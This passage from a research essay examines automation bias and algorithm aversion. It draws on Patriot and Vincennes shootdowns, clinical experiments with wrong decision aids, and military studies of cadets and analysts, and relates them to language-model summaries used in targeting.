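The Army also had reason to worry about the opposite error. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Ding traces the failure to a timing error that built up when the computer ran for a long time without a restart. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but had given it low priority.

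### What the inquiries blamed

Ding cites the defense analyst Paul Scharre's finding that operational tests had already shown that the Patriot's classification rules could misidentify aircraft as anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither corrected the problem nor covered it in operators' training. Mode 4 had also performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Ding blames the Pentagon's process for buying software, in which contractors wrote the requirements, built the system and let its users test it near the end, when changing the design was too expensive.

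The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, where tracks are more ambiguous. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the mode could not reliably handle unusual situations involving aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the mode. The guidance changed in 1991 because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to direct each step of an interception. Automatic mode explains the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado shootdown. In the Tornado case, the British board described a crew who decided to fire, and it did not list automatic mode as a factor.

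The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had been trained to recognize threats in general, but not the specific threats from Iraq or false alarms. The Army's own board criticized an emphasis on "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley adds that after 1991 the Army had assigned less experienced people to Patriot crews and given them less training.

Isolation affected more than the one battery with missing equipment. Planners assumed that Patriots, radar planes and Navy ships shared their data and matched up their tracks. The Defense Science Board found that the communication links and software for this did not exist, and that a battery could be "very much alone".

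Crews trusted the system because the Army taught them to, and the board thought this trust would have made sense under a heavy missile attack. The Army's own trust came largely from the 1991 Gulf War, when it and Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, claimed success rates of up to 80 percent. According to NBC News Clone, congressional auditors later put the figure at 9 percent. Hawley describes self-congratulation turning into complacency. The Army also did not act on reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war.

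### Operator bias or designed-in reliance

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado showed little automation bias, because they had almost no access to contrary evidence. The display and the unanswered IFF signal both indicated a threat, and the crew could not easily get the wider air picture. Delaying was the one thing that would probably have helped, but they followed their Army training, which discouraged it.

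Automation bias is more plausible in the F/A-18 shootdown. Staff at three sites accepted the false track, someone broke procedure, and the Army board believed that the evidence for aborting was available. But the published findings don't describe that evidence or show how the operators would have interpreted the radar data without the missile label, so nobody can separate the label's influence from an honest misreading of the data.

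There is a stronger case that the Army had built in the reliance on automation. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning of what could happen if the Army kept using Patriot in automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. After the war, a senior member of the investigating team told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot during OIF" (Operation Iraqi Freedom). This account comes from Hawley and favors him. But the Army study he led, the Patriot Vigilance Project, began as an inquiry into operators' alertness and ended with a warning against blaming them too much.

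Analysts agree less about the remedy. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control. Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have done much, given how little time and information they had to override a classification. Hawley wants crews to use hard cases to learn when to trust the system, but he also thinks people are very bad at monitoring a machine that rarely requires them to act. An Army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

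After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that approval, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more missiles to intercept. The Army later added oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that similar incidents still happened in tests when something unexpected occurred.

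### The Vincennes

The cruiser Vincennes, by contrast, had the right data in its computer. On July 3, 1988, it was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The crew thought the airliner was an F-14 fighter, and the captain decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared on radar. The ship's missiles killed all 290 people on board. According to Ding, the official investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing. The crew had reported that it was descending, as an attacker might.

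Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite this as a case of people rejecting a correct machine, but that is only partly right. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes how Aegis picked up the airliner's civilian IFF signal, but an operator also received a military signal from a plane on the ground and wrongly attached it to the airliner. The officer coordinating air defense accepted this because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both kinds of signal. The officer also had a sailor check the published flight schedule, but the sailor misread it and found no such flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and its route crossed a time zone.

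Ding offers several explanations for the reports that the airliner was descending. The display did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings in their heads or on scratch pads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. The crew may also have mistaken the falling distance to the airliner for a falling altitude. Or Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to an American plane that was landing on a carrier, in which case operators who asked about the old number would have received the American plane's data.

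The Navy and Congress blamed the Vincennes shootdown on "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously fit the evidence to the attack they expect. Later researchers put more weight on information overload and clumsy displays. Both explanations could be true, since a display that is hard to read makes it easier for people to see what they expect. Either way, teaching the Vincennes crew to distrust their computer would not have helped, although more distrust by the Patriot crew might have saved the Tornado.

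A more recent shootdown fits the definition of automation bias better than the Tornado shootdown does. On December 22, 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s that were returning to their carrier and hit one, whose crew ejected (Air Force Times, *Five minutes of chaos*, 2025). The watch had just changed, and the new operators did not know that the ship's IFF system was malfunctioning. According to The Washington Times (2025), the jets appeared as unknown contacts, although "multiple data points" should have shown that they were friendly. Task & Purpose quotes the investigators' finding that staff across the carrier group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". But the investigators also described a captain who had lost track of the situation and a team that could not help, so general confusion may explain the shootdown better than reliance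 on the IFF system does.

### From radar tracks to summaries

An officer who reads a language model's summary can be in a position similar to a Patriot crew's. Like the symbol on the crew's display, a sentence such as "the building is a command post" gives a conclusion without the criteria behind it. The officer may have only minutes to decide if the target is a mobile launcher. Real targets can also be rare among the sites examined, since most buildings in a city have no military use.

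The lack of an independent second source may be the most important similarity. Two Patriot batteries became more confident because they shared an error, and two analysts could likewise grow more confident if they read separate summaries of one faulty report.

Patriot's software applied set criteria to radar measurements, so investigators could find the rule that had failed and recommend tightening it. A sentence from a language model has no comparable rule behind it. However, the sentence can include a date, a source and an expression of doubt, and its reader can often go back to the original report.

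The Patriot crew in Kuwait also believed that a missile was about to hit them. Most buildings on a planned strike list will still be there tomorrow, and waiting seldom endangers the person who decides. Targeting staff who don't open the source reports despite having hours to do so have much less excuse than that crew had.

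## What happens when clinical decision aids are wrong

Medical researchers can measure how a computer's advice influences clinicians by giving some of them wrong advice and others right advice or none. Nobody can make the same comparison for the F/A-18 shootdown, because it can't be rerun without the missile label. Many participants in the medical experiments are trained professionals, so these experiments are the best measurements of how experts respond to a faulty aid.

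### How often wrong advice changes a decision

Goddard, a health informatics researcher at City University London, published a review of automation bias research with two colleagues in 2012 and described it at length in a doctoral thesis. Out of nearly 14,000 papers, 74 studies met the review's criteria, including 30 from healthcare and only 3 from the military.

Four healthcare experiments were similar enough to combine. Three tested people reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity, and one tested nurses checking drug orders. Participants who saw erroneous computer output made the matching mistake in 231 of 427 cases (54 percent), while those who worked without it made the same mistake in 172 of 407 (42 percent). After weighting the studies, Goddard estimated that the erroneous output increased the risk of a mistake by 26 percent, with a 95 percent confidence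 interval of 11 to 44 percent.

By these figures, nearly four in five of the mistakes that matched the computer's would have happened without it, presumably because the cases were hard. A study that counted only agreement with wrong advice would attribute all the matching mistakes to the computer.

Another four studies asked clinicians for an answer before and after they consulted an aid. Clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11 percent of cases, but corrections could outnumber these errors. In one study, 12 percent of cases went from wrong to right and 6 percent from right to wrong. In another, the share of right answers rose from 29 to 50 percent even though 7 percent of cases went from right to wrong.

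Goddard also found that studies rarely stated how accurate the aid was, which makes the range of 6 to 11 percent hard to interpret. It could mean that clinicians followed few of the mistakes of an aid that was wrong half the time, or most of the mistakes of an aid that was wrong in one case out of ten.

### The effort of checking

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies, six of them in healthcare, to find what tasks affected by automation bias had in common. They rated each task by how hard it was to check whether the automation was right. When people had only one task, the bias typically appeared if they were making a diagnosis rather than monitoring a process, and if checking was difficult.

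People may be more likely to accept an automated system's mistakes when its output is hard to check. A pilot can check an engine alarm by looking at a gauge, but a doctor who doubts a computer's reading of an ECG has to interpret the tracing, which is the whole task the computer was meant to help with. The link between difficulty of checking and automation bias is plausible but tentative, because few of the studies measured the size of the bias against a comparison group.

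However, easy checking does not remove the bias. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribed medicines for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list included one clearly dangerous medicine, and students could open a standard drug reference from the same screen. The software warned about the dangerous medicine for three patients, missed it and warned about a safe one for three others, and had its alerts turned off for the remaining three. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the reference.

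| Mistake | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student prescribed the dangerous medicine (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Student withheld a safe medicine (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped the students a great deal, but when the software failed to flag a danger, they did far worse than when they had no software. Interruptions and longer lists of medicines made no difference to the bias. The longer lists may not have been much harder, since students without alerts missed about half the dangers whether the list was long or short.

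*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) analyzes how the same students used the drug reference. In cases where they opened it, they spent 34 percent of their time on it with no alerts, 27 percent with wrong alerts and 18 percent with correct ones. Students who looked up the medicine in question made fewer mistakes, but 46 percent of those who opened the entry contradicting a false warning still followed the warning.

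The students also missed dangers even after opening the entry that described them. Inexperience probably explains some of this, because 35 percent did so without the software, compared with 46 percent when the software was wrong. Overload is a less likely explanation. An earlier analysis of the experiment found that students who made omission errors had a lower mental load than those who did not, perhaps because leaving the checking to the software made the job easier. An analyst who can open the source report with one click is in much the same position as these students.

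### Alert fatigue

Hospital staff also make the opposite mistake, ignoring warnings, even correct ones, after receiving too many that were false or trivial. This is called alert fatigue. It has the same result as algorithm aversion, although the cause may be habit rather than distrust. *Reduced Verification* notes that clinicians frequently override medication alerts.

False alerts can easily outnumber correct ones when dangerous prescriptions are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and the software catches all 10 but also flags 9 percent of the safe ones. Staff then see 99 alerts, and 89 of them are false. A doctor who dismisses every alert is right about nine times out of ten, and may have learned to dismiss them before a correct one appears.

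In the prescribing experiment, students overrode correct alerts in only 8 percent of cases. Their comments often mentioned the condition being treated or said that the patient already took the medicine regularly. The students saw too few alerts for fatigue to explain the overrides, so their readiness to obey alerts is a poor guide to how doctors respond on a ward where software interrupts them all day.

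People can ignore an aid's warnings and still trust it when it gives none. Goddard cites a distinction between compliance, which is acting when an aid signals a problem, and reliance, which is assuming that all is well when it signals none. A doctor who clicks through every alert may still assume that a prescription without one is safe. No-strike warnings could have the same effect in a dense city, where many proposed targets are near a school or a clinic. Analysts would get used to dismissing the warnings, but might still fail to check the map when none appeared.

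### Experienced readers and wrong AI output

Medical students may know too little to resist a wrong alert, but the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They thought a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

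| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group had practiced for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America. They resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced group, but still misread over half of the mammograms that came with one.

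These drops probably overstate the harm compared with having no AI. Both columns show radiologists who received advice, so the first includes any help from correct suggestions. After its perfect start, the supposed product was also wrong in 30 percent of cases, an error rate a hospital would be unlikely to tolerate for long.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later study, published in *Radiology*, of cancers that the AI had missed. The radiologists' median sensitivity, meaning the share of cancers they found, fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI wrongly indicated that there was nothing to find. Eye tracking showed that they also took fewer and shorter looks at these images. Compared with the prescribing experiment, this is more direct evidence that people search less when software reports no problem.

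Experience may help readers resist false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI marks and once without. Some marks wrongly indicated an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of the wrongly marked scans as clear without the AI, but only 23 percent with it. For moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60 to 47 percent. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent as clear both times.

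With only three readers at each level, this could easily be due to who took part. But the difference from the mammogram study has a plausible explanation. A mark points to one spot, which an expert can examine and dismiss, whereas a rating judges the whole image and doesn't show the reader where to look for the mistake. A sentence such as "the building is a command post" is more like the rating, unless it cites the report it came from.

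Wrong readings have also harmed patients outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of ECGs that computers had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drug treatment in 10 percent.

### Flawed advice from a language model

The clinical experiment most like reading a model-written intelligence summary took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They could use ordinary medical references and, if they wished, read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of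 the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. The physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1 percent with flawed ones.

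Those averages include three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on these, the physicians with flawed advice chose the right diagnosis only about 62 percent of the time in the other three. About 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect of the flawed advice on those who did must have been larger.

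The trial shows that physicians were still open to automation bias after 20 hours of training, even when they were free to ignore the model. It can't show whether the training helped, since everyone took it. Like the mammogram study, it compares wrong advice with right advice, so it also doesn't show how the physicians would have done without a model.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of research on AI in medical education, reports that in a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were without AI advice. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, though that figure probably refers to odds. The review also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong output.

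*Augmentation or erosion?* calls it a plausible concern that fluent text is more misleading than a score or a colored box, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. The drop was smaller in the Pakistani trial than in the mammogram study, but this doesn't settle the question because the tasks, the scoring and the share of wrong advice all differed.

### When doctors use good advice too little

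Doctors can also lose accuracy by relying too little on a model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked on up to six written cases in an hour, some with access to a language model. The median score was 76 percent with access and 74 percent without, a difference well within chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access.

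According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a later trial found a modest improvement with GPT-4, and other recent work suggests larger benefits when physicians are trained in AI. But the Pakistani physicians had such training too, so training that helps people get more out of a model evidently doesn't always teach them to notice when it is wrong.

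Medical Economics reports on an essay that blames algorithm aversion for part of the problem. About 75 percent of studies on the subject find this aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. This complicates the finding that experience protects against wrong advice, because an expert who discounts all advice will look resistant to automation bias in any test that counts only cases where the advice was wrong.

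The strongest evidence in favor of AI support comes from a large randomized trial in Sweden, reported by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. According to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sorted mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

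Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). False alarms did not increase: 98.5 percent of women without cancer were correctly cleared in both groups. The rate of cancers found between screenings was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it (HealthDay, 2026).

These results are compatible with the experiments on wrong advice. The experimenters made the aid wrong often so that they would have enough errors to study. They measured how people respond when an aid is wrong, whereas the Swedish trial measured the overall effect of a mostly correct aid across tens of thousands of mammograms. Radiologists in the trial may well have overlooked some cancers because the AI missed them, but they found more than enough others to make up for it. Some of the benefit may also have come from the sorting, which let pairs of radiologists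 concentrate on the mammograms that most needed them.

### From the hospital to the targeting cell

An army can't assume it would get the Swedish result. Hospitals usually find out whether they were right. A cancer that screening missed tends to cause symptoms later, and the Swedish researchers could count these cases because health services went on treating the women. After a strike, the evidence may be under rubble in territory the attacker does not control. If software overlooks a target, the army may never find out, and without a count of missed targets it can't calculate a figure like the Swedish 80.5 percent.

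Experience may also protect targeting officers less than it protects radiologists. Over 15 years, a radiologist has many chances to compare an image with what a biopsy later showed, while a targeting officer may learn the truth about very few buildings.

Hospitals can also repeat a test. The Swedish figures imply that out of every 1,000 women, screening with AI flagged about 6 who had cancer and about 15 who did not. This is acceptable because flagged women get more tests before anyone treats them. On a strike list with the same proportions, most of the buildings would not be military targets. The same accuracy might be good enough for deciding which sites to check again by drone.

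An enemy, unlike a tumor, can also deliberately mislead the software by setting up decoys, moving into civilian buildings or changing how it talks on the radio. An aid that was accurate last month may no longer be, and its mistakes may occur where the enemy wants them.

These differences weaken the case for AI's benefits more than they weaken the evidence of bias. The Swedish gains depended on an aid that was accurate for the women it screened. The prescribing experiment had none of a hospital's usual safeguards. The students could not order another test, and the researchers did not debrief them until they had finished, so in those respects they were closer to targeting staff than to doctors on a ward.

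Three findings should therefore carry over. Trained people follow some wrong advice even after a warning that it may be wrong. They search less when software reports no problem. Some open the right source and still miss what it says. The exact rates will not carry over, because they depend on the users, the task and the accuracy of the aid. Lyell and colleagues caution that their figures do not give the rate even in working hospitals.

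Targeting staff might be more careful than people diagnosing fictional patients because the stakes are real, although the clinicians who accepted wrong ECG readings had real patients. The Pakistani physicians, however, had over 12 minutes per case and could check the model's diagnosis against every symptom in the case description. An officer who reads only a summary can't check it against the source intelligence and may have less time, so the trial may understate how often a flawed summary would mislead its reader.

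## Experiments with soldiers, cadets and analysts

Experiments on military personnel are much rarer than experiments on clinicians, though several teams have run new ones since 2022. In most of these experiments soldiers and cadets resisted the software, although much of the legal and ethical writing on AI in war assumes that officers will approve whatever the software proposes.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

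Horowitz and Kahn (2023) designed a short test that works equally well with civilians and soldiers. They ran it in 2022 with 9,000 adults from the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, China and Russia. *International Studies Quarterly* published the results in 2024.

Participants first learn to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classify ten partly obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. They answer, usually receive advice, and can then change their answer. The advice comes from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and a short note describes this source as either extensively tested or still in testing. About half of the advice, chosen at random, is wrong.

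In the full sample, people changed their answers more often when the note said the source was well tested. Automation bias also varied with how much people knew about AI, in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little background were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias leveled off among those with the most background. However, only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the quiz questions about AI correctly.

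### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the test to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. The director of a compulsory course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

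Cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public did so in 9.0 percent, by the paper's main count. Each group failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than similar civilians but just as prone to algorithm aversion, and that aversion is much more common than bias in both groups. The finding on automation bias is well supported, but the finding on aversion is not.

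| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (regression) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Gave up a right answer when wrong AI advice contradicted it (rough estimate) | 35% | 11% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

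The main count covers only the five easier rounds, because in the harder ones a feature was completely hidden and nobody could check the advice. But the count also includes rounds with correct advice, in which automation bias is impossible, so 3.9 percent understates how often wrong advice misled the cadets. The regression uses only rounds with wrong AI advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes toward AI. It predicts that cadets follow wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public 18.2 percent of the time (15.0 to 21.3).

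Even these figures understate how often people give up a right answer, because they include participants who had already chosen the wrong answer and so couldn't switch to it. If participants did about as well in these rounds as in practice, the public gave up roughly 35 percent of the right answers that wrong advice contradicted, and the cadets gave up 11 percent. But the public scored barely better than chance in practice, and a person who is guessing has good reason to follow a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests.

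A more serious problem is that the aversion figures may include people who agreed with the advice. About half of the advice was correct, so an aversion rate of 45 percent of all rounds means that people "rejected" around nine in ten pieces of correct advice. Yet the cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right on their own, so most of them probably already had the right answer when the correct advice arrived and kept it because they agreed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may not switch because they are confident in their first answer, rather than because they distrust the advice. But if theount also includes people who agreed, it can't show that aversion is more common than bias.

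The design also favors people who ignore advice. When there are only two possible answers, advice that is wrong half the time is useless, so the best policy is to ignore it. A cadet who distrusted all advice would do as well on the automation bias measure as one who weighed each piece carefully.

### What influenced the cadets

The cadets changed their answers in 6.5 percent of rounds with AI advice and 6.1 percent with human advice, which was not a significant difference. The test therefore measured how open they were to advice in general more than any special deference to machines.

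The note about testing had a larger effect. Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the source was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration, since testing is a sensible reason to trust a system, but the source described as well tested was no more accurate than the other. A cadet who believes such a note would presumably also believe a manufacturer's inflated claims, which armies sometimes receive, as with the early success rates claimed for Patriot.

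Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the cadets more resistant to wrong advice, but they say they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public and were more enthusiastic about its uses, but also more skeptical of its accuracy. More of the public agreed than disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, by 27 percentage points, while more cadets disagreed than agreed, by 7 points.

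In the regression, though, neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes toward it predicted who followed wrong advice. This is some evidence against AI education as the explanation. The groups also differed in nationality, and the cadets took the test three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar to many people.

The test covers only commission errors, so it can't show whether the cadets are less prone to omission errors too.

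### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky used a more realistic task in *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026). They built a replica of a military targeting decision-support system and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Their University of Haifa project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, had left open whether officers would defer more to AI or to human analysts.

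*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the software. The gap was especially clear when a strike would cause high collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

More information about the recommendation made participants less averse to the software. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the second experiment added three points of source data to the strike scenarios. Shereshevsky writes that more detail "eliminated" the gap between the two groups, but the paper's abstract says only that explanations reduced the aversion.

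This is the most direct evidence that military personnel can be wary of targeting software. But it only compares trust in two sources, and people who trust software less than they trust their colleagues may still trust both too much. Suppose 60 of 100 proposed targets are valid, and officers approve 85 when a human analyst proposes them and 75 when software does. By this measure, the officers are averse to the software, yet they still approve at least 15 invalid targets that it proposes.

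Reluctance is also easier to defend when many civilians could die. An officer who can't see why the software chose a building has little to justify the expected harm. But if human analysts are no more accurate than the software, their proposals deserve the same doubt.

Participants who saw the source data may have stopped caring who the source was because they could judge the evidence themselves, which would be good. Or the extra detail may have made the software look more credible, whether or not it was right. A higher approval rate is consistent with both explanations.

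Aversion also does not necessarily mean fewer strikes. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. An officer who rejected half of the AI's targets would still approve 175 in a week.

### A rifle or a camera

Cadets in an Australian study paid even less attention to AI. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024 (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). The trainees played gunners protecting colleagues with a remote-controlled weapon. They watched 12 film clips of about 20 seconds each, moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

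In one series of clips, a person came out of a cabin carrying either a rifle or a camera. In the other, a person walked past a colleague with either a gun or a phone. Some clips had labels that imitated the output of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. The researchers had warned participants that this could happen.

Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference to whether participants made the correct decision. The object the person was carrying mattered much more. If the researchers used an ordinary logistic model, their coefficients for the sharper clips in the first series imply that participants decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the person had a rifle but only 29 percent of the time when it was a camera, which would mean they shot most of the people holding cameras.

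Dobos and colleagues think participants relied on what they saw and may have discounted the labels because of the warning. If so, they often misjudged what they saw, and correct labels did not prevent those errors. That would be algorithm aversion with serious consequences, and it is better evidence of the problem than the 45 percent figure from the aircraft test.

However, the study is too small to show that labels have no effect. For the sharper clips in the second series, the coefficient for correct labels was 0.44 with a standard error of 0.39, which is compatible with either a considerable benefit or none.

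### Robot advice about killing

Civilians in another simulation followed a machine's advice much more readily. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments in which people identified targets as enemies or not and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions, which made them considerably less accurate. A robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen, though participants trusted a more humanlike virtual robot slightly more than the least humanlike one.

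The difference between soldiers and civilians may explain part of the contrast with the other studies, but the task probably matters too. Holbrook's participants saw a rapid series of images with symbols marking friends and enemies, and then had to remember which symbol had gone with one of the images. When the robot contradicted them, they could not look at the image again. The Australian trainees could see the person on the screen, and the West Point cadets had a guide to the aircraft's features.

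This fits the clinical research, in which automation bias was more common when checking was difficult. It also suggests that an officer with only a summary may be more like Holbrook's participants than like the trainees, because the officer cannot see the evidence directly.

### Caution in a test and caution on duty

Shereshevsky complains that scholars have repeated the claim about automation bias in targeting so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. The complaint is fair, because these experiments make it hard to maintain that soldiers defer to software automatically. But people who worry about over-trust can still argue that staff start out cautious and check less as the weeks go by.

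These tests were too short to show complacency developing. Participants made ten decisions in the aircraft test and 12 in the Australian study. Half of the advice in the aircraft test was wrong, so participants had little chance to become complacent. An analyst on a targeting staff may read hundreds of accurate summaries before a bad one arrives.

The cadet experiment also did not reproduce the fatigue that follows a night shift or the demands of competing work. The median cadet finished in 12 minutes.

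Participants' mistakes in these tests could not kill anyone, and real stakes might make officers more careful. Shereshevsky cites research showing that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the risks are high. But refusing a machine's advice can also be dangerous in war. The Patriot crew in Kuwait thought a missile would hit them within a minute, and none of the participants had a comparable reason to follow the software's advice.

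People may also behave more carefully when they know that researchers will examine their choices. An anonymous commenter on Schneier on Security raised this possibility about the Israeli study, contrasting its results with reports that officers in Gaza approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds. The effect could be small, since telling pilots they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference in an earlier experiment. Still, the Israeli study's participants may well have known about the controversy over targeting software, and may have wanted to show that they did not approve targets without scrutiny.

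Participants could also refuse the advice without consequences. An officer on duty may have a quota, an impatient commander or a procedure that requires nothing beyond the software's output. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing the effect of such procedures with teams in a laboratory.

Surveys of attitudes don't fill these gaps. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes an experiment in which American military personnel's willingness to work with AI depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations. It also cites a 2017 article in which Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald found that soldiers preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones when ground forces were under fire. Such preferences matter when an army decides what to buy, but they are a weaker guide to what an analyst will do with a summary, as the students in the founding experiment on automation bias showed.

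### Intelligence analysts with a language model

One experiment came much closer to the work of an intelligence staff. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, tested deepCOM, a German tool that uses a language model to answer questions about a collection of documents and summarize each one. The tool also highlights names, places and dates. One of the four authors worked for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company.

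Thirty soldiers from a master's program in intelligence and security studies took part, and the researchers excluded one for technical reasons. The soldiers had to brief a military leader on the 2017 poison gas attack in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, using 50 news articles, only about a third of which were directly useful. The sources also disagreed about what had happened. Western governments said the Syrian air force had dropped the gas, while Syria, Russia and Iran said conventional bombs had hit an insurgent store of it.

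Fourteen participants had the AI functions. The other 15 had a keyword search and saw the first words of each paragraph where the AI group saw a summary. Both groups had 25 minutes to answer questions and five more to estimate the probability of various statements. Seven experienced military analysts did the same work without the AI functions or a time limit, taking an average of three hours and 49 minutes. The researchers used the analysts' answers as the standard.

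The group with AI scored 18.2 points on average, compared with 11.5 for the group without it. Its probability estimates were also closer to the experts'. For example, almost all the experts thought it highly unlikely that the gas was anything other than sarin, chlorine or a mixture of the two. Most of the AI group agreed, while the other group on average rated it merely unlikely.

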